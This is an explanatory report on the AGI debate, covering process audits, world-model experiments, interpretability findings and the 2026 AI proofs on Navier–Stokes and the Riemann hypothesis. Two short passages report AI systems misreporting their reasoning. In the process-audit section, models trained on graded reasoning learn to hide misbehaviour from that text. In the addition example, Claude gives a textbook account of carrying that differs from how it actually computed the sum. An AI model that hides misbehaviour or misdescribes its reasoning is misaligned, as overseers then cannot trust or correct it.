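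Feser denies that the dispute is about evidence. He says we know that even the most convincing trick by magicians such as Penn and Teller isn't magic, because they use sleight of hand and illusion. He argues that computers likewise respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not their meanings, so better programs can only give better simulations. But nerve cells also respond to physical signals, and people still understand things. One of Feser's readers asked how people come to grasp meanings, since they too learn language from physical signals and other people's behaviour. Another asked whether there was anything specific that Feser thought a computer could never do, and his article doesn't name anything.

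### What a process audit would measure

Feser and Searle rule out every ordinary computer in advance, so their arguments don't require examining how a particular one works. Richardson and colleagues, most of them at Macquarie University in Sydney, want people to examine how a result was produced, because they hold that intelligence consists in the process of trying, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of it.

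They distinguish three ways in which two systems can match. Systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, which is all that the Turing test checks. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems strongly equivalent if they also used the same step-by-step procedure and the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues rename that standard "hard equivalence" and set it aside, because a computer has no need to copy a brain's procedure. They use "strong equivalence" for a match on seven features of the process:

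- producing attempts and revising those that fail
- returning to a problem over time and building on earlier work
- staying with uncertainty without settling too soon on an answer
- letting the material, such as a proof or a set of data, change the course of the work
- judging which problems are worth working on
- answering to others who challenge the work
- changing as a result of the work, so that the next problem goes differently

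They used published research to rate nine kinds of AI system on these features, and credited none with fully carrying out more than two. All nine try and discard answers, although reasoning models without tools do so only on hard tasks. Seven respond to their material, as when a coding agent changes its plan after a test fails. But in every case a person sets the goal. The ratings depend heavily on strict definitions. A system that reads its own notes from last week earns no credit for returning to a problem, because the earlier work is stored in the notes rather than in the system.

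Richardson and colleagues propose replacing such ratings with measurements from "process audits", which would give people and machines the same tasks and score what they do along the way. The researchers describe four probes.

| Probe | What the tester does | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Ill-posed problem | Asks for a single answer without giving enough information | Noticing the gap, considering other readings and holding back |
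| Mid-task perturbation | Adds new information partway through | Revising the approach |
| Dialogical challenge | Disputes the current answer | Dealing with the substance of the objection |
| Sustained return | Sets the same or a related problem in a later session, with any stored record removed | Using what the solver learned the first time |

Two solvers with the same answer could get different scores, and one with a worse answer could score higher. This is a problem for the criterion, because an expert who sees the solution at once shows less trial and revision than a beginner who gets it wrong six times. A person with severe amnesia who reasons well from a notebook would also fail the last probe. The cycle of trial and revision is not enough for generality either, since Richardson and colleagues also find it in bee swarms and slime moulds. Anyone using an audit to decide what counts as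 an AGI would still have to add a condition about breadth and choose a pass mark.

Testers would also need to guard against reasoning that is only for show. A model's written reasoning often leaves out what produced its answer, and developers could train a model to remark that a question is ill-posed. Richardson and colleagues warn that grading the steps of a model's reasoning can teach it to leave misbehaviour out of the text while continuing to misbehave. Three of their probes partly avoid this problem by changing the situation and checking whether the solver's behaviour changes too, which is harder to fake, especially if the testers keep the changes secret.

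Richardson and colleagues call their work a theoretical study. They have not run an audit and report no data, though they say that other researchers' benchmarks already cover parts of three probes. The nearest thing to an audit is an experiment by Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*. They gave people and AI agents tasks in decision-making, working memory and planning, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by how they did them. Even when people and agents performed equally well, the classifier reached an average AUC of 0.88, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen person and agent correctly about 88 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

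The result shows that researchers can measure differences in process that don't appear in scores. It doesn't show that the agents' process was worse, and Block's Martians would presumably fail the same test. The researchers also found that training a model on human processes in one task made it more human-like on that task, but most of the gain disappeared on other tasks. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, which may give them an interest in finding that agents can be told apart from humans.

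### Does the system produce anything new?

Some critics also require a general intelligence to originate knowledge, not merely recombine what people already know. Deutsch, for example, requires that it create new explanations.

Originating something can't just mean producing an output that nobody has seen before. The statistician William Briggs points out in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* that the simplest statistical model does that. A line fitted to the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) gives 9 for an input of 4.5, which was not in the data, and nobody thinks the line is intelligent. But if "recombining" covers everything that starts from existing knowledge, people never originate anything either. Darwin drew on Malthus's account of population and on what breeders knew about pigeons, and every mathematical proof combines axioms and earlier theorems.

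To test the argument that models only recombine their training data, its proponents have to specify what would count as more than recombination. One sign would be solving problems whose solution method appears nowhere in the training data. Others would be revising beliefs after new observations, as Astra already does in ARC-AGI-3 games, and finding errors by checking against the world, not just for consistency. In a stricter test, developers would train a model only on texts from before some discovery and see whether it could make the discovery itself. They would have to keep every later text out of the training data, and a single success might be partly due to luck or hints in the question.

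When a system makes a discovery that is new to everyone, judges can establish that the result is correct and previously unpublished. It is harder to tell whether the system merely combined existing methods, and outsiders usually can't search its training data. Even after a complete search, judges would have to decide how different a method must be to count as new. The demand is therefore easier to apply as a question of degree than as a yes-or-no condition.

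### Why this is not an argument about training

A process criterion depends on how a system works, which makes it different from the claim that next-token training rules out understanding. Block notes that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, with no programmers at all. It is unintelligent because of how it works, whatever its history. By the same reasoning, a system that had learned only by predicting text could pass a process audit that a system trained by reinforcement failed.

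Testers can also apply the criterion to a finished system without knowing how its developers trained it. Centaur, a language model that researchers fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, predicts people's behaviour better than specialised models do. But Richardson and colleagues report that it often still fits people's choices when testers remove the instructions or make them misleading. People rely on the instructions, so Centaur can't be reaching its predictions the way people reach their choices. The testers discovered this by changing the input, and another model with the same kind of training might have behaved differently.

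Richardson and colleagues sometimes slip back into an argument about training. They write that models learn from the finished products of human thought and that more such text cannot supply the missing process. By their own criterion, this is a prediction that would be proved wrong if a model passed the audits.

People may ask how a result was produced for two different reasons. Some treat the process as evidence about untested abilities, as people did with Deep Blue, so it matters less to them as the system passes a wider range of tests. Others think intelligence consists in the process itself. They can run the same audits, but an audit can't show that their definition is right.

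## What experiments show about models trained to predict the next token

Whether predicting text teaches a model anything beyond the statistics of word forms is partly a factual question that researchers can test. They train a model from scratch on data from a small world whose rules they know completely, such as a board game or a street map, and look for those rules inside the model. Ordinary text doesn't allow such a clean comparison, because nobody can write down everything about the world that a newspaper describes.

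### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc may change colour several times during a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games. Each of the 60 move tokens stood for a square on which a player can place a disc. The researchers did not give the model the rules or tell it which squares were neighbours. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its preferred next move was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of positions from new games, compared with 93 per cent before training.

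To check whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, leaving out all those that opened on the square C5, a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate on games it had not seen was still only 0.02 per cent.

The researchers then looked for the board inside the model with a probe, a small separate program trained to read a fact from the numbers a model calculates on the way to its answer. The best probe was wrong about whether a square was empty, black or white only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for a similar probe of an untrained model.

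A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the internal board. They changed one square, for example from white to black, and compared the model's next moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal ones it included. Without the edit, the average was 2.68. The method worked just as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, which the model can't have seen in training.

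Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the Othello model's record of the board was simpler than it had seemed. The model labelled discs "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was, instead of black or white. A much simpler probe that used these labels got 99.6 per cent of squares right, and the researchers could change the model's record of the board by adding a single list of numbers to its internal state. But late in the game the model often worked out the legal moves before it had worked out the whole board, apparently by using shortcuts.

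The result has held up in larger models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven kinds of model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on enough random games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. It would have stayed below about 0.2 per cent if the models had tracked the board equally well after their own moves. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models worse at Othello.

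Yuan and Søgaard present their findings as a counter-example to Bender and Koller. The findings contradict the claim that predicting sequences teaches a model only which items tend to occur together. They are weaker evidence against the octopus argument, because a list of Othello moves completely determines the position, whereas the messages the octopus intercepted left out what a coconut looks like.

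*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) comes closer to Bender and Koller's example of a model that has read Java without seeing what any program does. It describes a model trained on programs that move through a grid. In the training text, each program followed a few examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but the stages in between were never shown. A probe could still read those stages from the model's internal numbers, and it became more accurate as the model trained.

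To test whether the probe had learned to run the programs itself, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions meant and trained new probes on the altered meanings. The new probes did worse, which suggests that the original meanings were represented in the model. The before-and-after grids serve much the same purpose as the unit tests in Bender and Koller's concession about Java. Jin and Rinard's model learned the meaning from the grids through next-token training alone, without any special component for interpreting them.

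### Directions around Manhattan

Choosing legal moves is weaker evidence of an internal model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move over 99 per cent of the time because the columns take so long to fill.

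Researchers devised stricter tests and applied them to models trained on taxi directions in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections. Each example gave an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from routes that wandered at random. All three chose a legal turn almost every time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route on 97 per cent of new trips.

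Two taxis that reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination can continue in the same ways. On a test of whether a model treated such taxis alike, the model trained on random rides scored only 0.50 out of 1, and the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-ride model's directions, some streets ran in impossible directions or crossed over other streets.

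Detours caused more obvious failures. When the testers replaced 1 per cent of moves with the legal move the model rated least likely, the share of trips completed by the shortest-route model fell from 99 to 66 per cent. A typical ride in its training data has about 40 moves, so roughly a third of trips would include at least one detour, and almost all of those must have failed. The random-ride model did much better, completing 51 per cent of trips even when the testers replaced three moves in four.

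In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the same models in *World Modeling in Transformers* and reached a different conclusion about the random-ride model, finding that it contained an accurate map. To check that the model used the map, they changed its internal record of its position to another intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model then chose the right move from the new intersection. It never did so without the edit.

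Researchers attribute the navigation model's mistakes to losing track of its position. The model stores its codes for thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so the codes overlap. On long trips the signal for the true position weakens, and the code for a wrong intersection can become stronger. The model then suggests a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the true one. The test trips typically began 32 moves from their destination, compared with 9 in training. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of trips with no illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. The model often recovered from its mistakes by using its record of recent positions. LeCun's formula does not account for the possibility of recovery.

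The models trained on shortest routes did not have a good map. The table uses Beckmann and colleagues' measurements to compare two models of the same size, both trained only to predict the next token.

| Measure | Altered shortest routes | Random rides |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections that the researchers could reliably identify from the model's internal state | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Streets that a probe could recover | 12.2% | 89.2% |
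| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Trips completed with frequent forced detours | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The random-ride model had about three times as much training data, but the variety of the rides probably mattered more. Rides that always follow an efficient route contain no examples of what happens after a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues saw the same pattern in Othello, where a model trained on random games handled forced moves and one trained on championship games failed immediately. These differences can't come from the next-token objective, which was the same in every case.

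### Planets without gravity

Predicting a world accurately may still not require its underlying law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of where the planets would go next were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet, using a limited number of correct answers. By Newton's law of gravitation, that force is

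F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the force to a quarter.

The model's answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. A program that searched for the formula that best fit those answers found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison system given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

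Vafa and colleagues found that when Othello models were trained further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. They suggest that next-token training leads models to group together situations that allow the same next tokens. Othello-GPT encodes the board, but that encoding may help less than one would expect on a new task that uses the board for another purpose.

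Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that much of the failure with planets came from how Vafa and colleagues had presented the data, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, the model could not tell that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places, and its internal map of space was still poor after 20 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added small random errors to the positions so that the model would learn to correct its own mistakes.

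The model then learned different things depending on how many past positions it could see. With 100, its internal numbers encoded the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. With only the last two, it encoded the force almost perfectly. Two recent positions are enough to work out the next one from Newton's law, but a short stretch of an orbit gives much less information about the shape of the whole ellipse. The longer memory gave better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would not favor Newton's account over Kepler's.

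This doesn't show that a model would discover Newton's law by itself. Liu and colleagues already knew the law when they limited the model's memory to two positions, and all their planets orbited the same kind of sun. They also used probes to search for the force and didn't repeat Vafa and colleagues' test of what the model does on a new task. But an ellipse correctly describes an orbit, so a model that has learned one has learned something about planets, even if it hasn't learned why they move that way.

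### Inside large language models

Models that learn from general text are much harder to check. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tried their 2024 tests on some of them, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two lists of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, its answers about which further clues were possible often differed between the lists, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 on this test. GPT-4 could therefore solve the puzzles without keeping a consistent record of what the clues allowed.

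Anthropic's researchers studied how such answers come about in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). They built a simplified, easier-to-interpret copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, and traced how the copy's parts influenced each other. They then checked their conclusions by switching those parts on or off in the original model.

In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the parts of the model that represent the word "rabbit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those parts, the line ended in "habit". When they activated the parts for "green", the line ended naturally in "green" but no longer rhymed. The model evidently chose an ending and then wrote towards it. Training for the next token can encourage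 this, because knowing the ending makes the words that lead up to it easier to predict.

The same researchers traced how the model added 36 and 59. One set of parts estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out that the last digit had to be 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Together these gave 95, without using a table of every sum or the method children learn at school. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as a textbook would. Its explanation was a prediction of what people write about addition, which is good reason to doubt a model's account of its own reasoning.

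The researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only part of what the model did. The published cases are therefore better evidence of what such a model can do than of how it usually works.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) reports a more general structure. The idea of a global workspace comes from a theory of the brain in which most processing is automatic, while a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once. In this theory, the shared information is what people can describe, deliberately hold in mind and reason with.

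According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each internal pattern influences what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. This identified the concepts that the model was ready to put into words. They form a distinct set, which the researchers call the J-space, and it had all five properties they sought in a workspace. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) locates the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers. The two neuroscientists wrote this commentary after several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions.

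*J-Space*, an explainer on the website Hugging Face, concludes that the work on this workspace neither demonstrates subjective experience nor rules it out. The discovery of the workspace suggests that Claude has something more organised than a collection of word associations, but it doesn't show that next-token training produced that organisation, because Claude has also had other training. Anthropic was studying its own product, so replications on other companies' models would strengthen the case.

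Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) argue in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* that standard language models rely primarily on surface-level co-occurrence and so fail to build globally consistent representations. GPT-4's answers to the seating puzzles fit that description, but Othello-GPT and the random-ride model do not. The claim may still be right about much of what models learn from ordinary text, which is less complete and less varied than millions of random games.

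### Likely answers and unlikely ones

A good way to test whether next-token training affects a model's behaviour is to give it a task whose correct answer doesn't depend on how common that answer is in text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) does this with simple ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding rule is the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an odd string of words. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when they were likely sequences of words, but only 13 per cent when they were unlikely.

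For example, suppose the letters of the cipher favour the correct but odd message over an ordinary-sounding one by 4 to 1, while the model's training on text favours the ordinary one by 10 to 1. If the model combines the two, the odds are 10 to 4 in favour of the wrong answer. If it decodes more carefully, so that the letters favour the correct message by 100 to 1, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of the right answer. Better reasoning therefore reduces the effect of training, but the preference for familiar text remains and causes some errors.

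In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, which had been extensively trained to reason. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tests. But on all four tasks in the comparison, which included ciphers, Pig Latin and writing a list of words in reverse order, it was still more accurate when the correct output was likely. It also used fewer reasoning tokens to reach likely answers.

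Both papers studied models that were new at the time, but o1 is now two years old, so the results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a system like Astra. McCoy and colleagues wrote that once we recognise language models as next-word predictors, it is remarkable that they can decode ciphers at all, and they did not present the effect as proof that the models are unintelligent.

People are also biased toward the words they expect. Proofreaders miss errors because they see the expected word, and a listener in a noisy room will often hear a common phrase in place of an unusual one. Unlike these models, a person told to decode a message letter by letter can usually ignore how odd the result sounds, though it takes longer. If a future model can do the same whenever it matters, the bias would have little bearing on whether the model is an AGI.

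### What reinforcement learning adds

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported an experiment in which it took a model trained to predict text and gave it reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without first training it on sample dialogues. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to correct its own work, although nobody had given it examples of how to do that.

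Reinforcement learning may improve a model's results by teaching it to reason, or by making it more often use reasoning it had already learned. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in 2025 by letting models attempt each problem many times. The versions with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but after enough attempts the original models had solved as many problems, and often more.

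A model that solves a problem on 2 per cent of its attempts will almost always fail on a single try, but it has a 99.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. Reinforcement learning that raised the rate to 60 per cent would make the model far more useful without giving it a solution it couldn't already produce.

Researchers at Nvidia reached a different result the same year in a study called ProRL. They trained a small model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, and it solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. The earlier finding may therefore apply better to short training runs than to long ones, and developers have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning.

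Neither result supports the training-method argument. If Yue and colleagues are right, models already had much of the ability to reason through these problems after next-token training, which should be impossible if the argument is correct. If the Nvidia result is typical, reinforcement learning can add abilities that next-token training did not produce, so the argument doesn't apply to systems trained with it.

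### Does training set a ceiling?

The experiments give good reason to think that next-token training has lasting effects on models. Models are better at likely answers than at unlikely ones, and they tend to group situations by what can come next. These effects do not by themselves show that there is a ceiling, a level of performance that a model could never pass however much training of the same kind it received.

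Vafa, Chen and colleagues proved that no such ceiling exists in principle for worlds with a finite number of states, such as a board game. If a model allows exactly the legal next tokens in every situation, it also accepts all the legal sequences and no others, because any sequence is a series of single steps. Perfect next-token prediction is therefore enough to recover the rules. Real models are only ever almost perfect, though, and the random player in the tall Connect 4 game shows that almost perfect prediction is not enough.

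Beckmann and colleagues followed one taxi model through its training and found that it first grouped intersections by their legal turns and only later learned to tell individual intersections apart. The pattern Vafa and colleagues saw in Othello may partly have been a stage the models would have passed with more training or more varied games.

Beckmann and colleagues also came close to testing the objective itself. They trained two models of the same size on the same random rides, one to predict only the next token and the other to predict its own next internal state as well. The extra task improved the internal map, from which a probe recovered 94.8 per cent of the streets, against 81.9 per cent for the other model. But when the testers forced detours, the two models completed almost the same share of trips, 78.5 and 77.5 per cent. Changing the training data had made a far larger difference.

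To show that next-token prediction has a ceiling, researchers would need a task that people can do and that the training data contains enough information to solve. As they trained larger and larger models on next-token prediction alone, the error rate would have to stop falling while it was still well above the human rate. A model of the same size, trained on the same data with a different objective, would also have to do better. Without that last comparison, the fault might lie in the data or in how the researchers presented it, as it partly did with the planets.

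A critic who uses that result against a system like Astra would also have to show that reinforcement learning did not raise the model above that level.

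## Solving a famous open problem: the mathematics results of 2026

Some people chose solving a famous open problem in mathematics as the test that would settle whether AI had reached AGI. A correct proof is hard to fake, and no training text can contain the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. The best-known list of such problems is the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between September and November, AI systems produced or helped to produce proofs about two more, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. People continued to disagree about AGI, partly because few of them had said in advance exactly what would count as a solution.

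### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to liquids and gases, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. In 1934 the French mathematician Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a loose sense, but nobody could show whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth has to stay smooth. The alternative is a blowup, in which the fluid's speed grows without limit within a finite time. Real water can't do that, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

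Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote Clay's official statement of the problem, which gives four ways to win the prize. Two require a proof that smooth flows last forever. The other two require a flow that breaks down, and allow a smooth outside force, such as stirring.

On 8 September OpenAI published a flow that breaks down under an outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex, which spirals inwards, stretches out and speeds up as it shrinks. An infinite force could produce an infinite speed, so the difficulty was to keep the force smooth. In OpenAI's solution, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous but almost cancel. They might come to 1,000,000 − 999,999 at one moment and 1,000,000,000 − 999,999,999 later, and the small remainder is the outside force. The abstract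 of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* gives the result for every positive viscosity, with the fluid's energy staying below a fixed limit.

Agents running on an unreleased model, which OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, found the proof. On 1 September the company's researchers set them to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours, finding a blowup without any outside force in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began, and Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*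 (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, and the finished paper is somewhat over 116 pages long. If a page holds roughly 1,000 tokens, they produced close to a million tokens for each one in the paper.

Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

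Its proof left open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. They promised in the paper to release a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, but they did not release it, so nobody outside the project can fully check the result. Several writers prematurely treated this harder version as solved.

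### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge were already working on blowups when OpenAI began. They were extending several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa on constructing blowups with outside forces. On 8 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge released AI-assisted proofs for several sets of equations, including one of a blowup in the Euler equations with an outside force. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes the Euler equations as a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it started after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

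Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their work, because the two had kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, and it recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler result. It added that anonymised data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Hindustan Times also quotes a stronger statement, which says an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way". Outsiders can't check either statement, because only OpenAI has its training records.

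The dispute matters for AGI as well as for credit. If a model had learned the main idea from somebody's drafts, its proof would be weaker evidence that it could find such ideas itself. Even if OpenAI's account is right, its researchers learned from the rumour that a great problem might be within reach, which helped persuade them to spend millions of dollars on it. Human mathematicians also try harder when they hear that a rival is close, so such a hint doesn't spoil the result. But if the threshold for AGI is only to "solve a famous problem", it is unclear whether such hints are acceptable.

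### Hundreds of results from single prompts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, which it said solved or made significant progress on hundreds of open problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. An independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had advised OpenAI on how to release the results.

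The model solved about 9 per cent of the 4,000 problems if each group of results answers one problem, or about 18 per cent if each manuscript does. Both estimates assume that the manuscripts are correct, and OpenAI has not yet produced Lean proofs for all of them.

*Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) criticised OpenAI for disclosing neither its procedure nor its failure rate. It argued that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or might only be making clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where a computer can check the answers. The 4,000 attempts give a rough failure rate, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems. A 9 per cent success rate would be astonishing on the hardest problems in every field, but much less so on questions that few people had ever tried.

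### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger but appear at irregular intervals. There are 78,498 primes below 1 million. A formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*), which is 129 too high. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at 1 million can't be more than about 550, and that limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

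In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the size of these errors to a function ζ(s), now known as the zeta function. It takes in a complex number s, which has two parts, like the coordinates of a point on a map, and gives back another. Riemann's hypothesis can be written as

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

The real part is the horizontal coordinate, so if the hypothesis is true, all the remaining zeros lie on one vertical line. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian reported in 2021 that trillions of zeros do, but there are infinitely many, and one zero off the line would make the hypothesis false.

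On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note, and the code also proves a broader version of the hypothesis for a family of similar functions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how they found it. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which functions replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on how many times a function is zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simplified case. Claude then suggested filling the gap with a chain of √X transformations called theta lifts, where the argument counts primes up to X. Counting primes up to 1 million would require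 a chain of 1,000.

Alpöge's timeline of the advances starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. So the proof drew on at least one discovery by a competitor's model.

The problem's official status had not changed by early December. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that Clay's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Clay will not consider a solution until a qualifying outlet has published it, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it, so it could not award the prize before the end of 2028. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that Clay's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one of "historic significance", but told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that Clay had not decided what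 to do.

Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had spent almost 12 years working without AI on a different proof from the one by Alpöge and Claude. He released an incomplete draft of more than 900 pages on the same day as Alpöge. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, which reproduces a New York Times report, says that Masullo's former doctoral supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, found the draft credible and without major gaps. Masullo said it was not fit for submission.

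### What a Lean check establishes

A Lean proof consists of steps that must each follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results by fixed rules. A small program, the kernel, checks every step, regardless of who wrote the proof or how long and untidy it is. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge admitted his code was "full of garbage" but pointed out that it compiles. The garbage makes the proof harder to read but doesn't affect its validity.

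The kernel checks only the exact statement in the code, which may not mean what a reader expects. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The kernel would accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, although in ordinary arithmetic the answer is −1. Similarly, an author could prove a statement that resembles the Riemann hypothesis but is much easier.

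In this case other people had formally stated the hypothesis before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding that formal statement to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed a joint statement certifying Alpöge's proof, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They used four criteria that a Lean blog had published eight days before he announced the proof. Volunteers put Mathlib's version of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.

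Another way to cheat in a proof is to add an unproved assumption without saying so. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms and that all 175,187 modules pass the kernel's check. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran these checks with Claude Code, a version of the system whose work he was checking. But the checkers are ordinary programs, and dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same proof file.

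The remaining risk is a fault in the kernel itself. Several other checkers, some written by independent programmers in different languages, also accepted the proof, so an error would have to get past them too. According to the full statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), two of these checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

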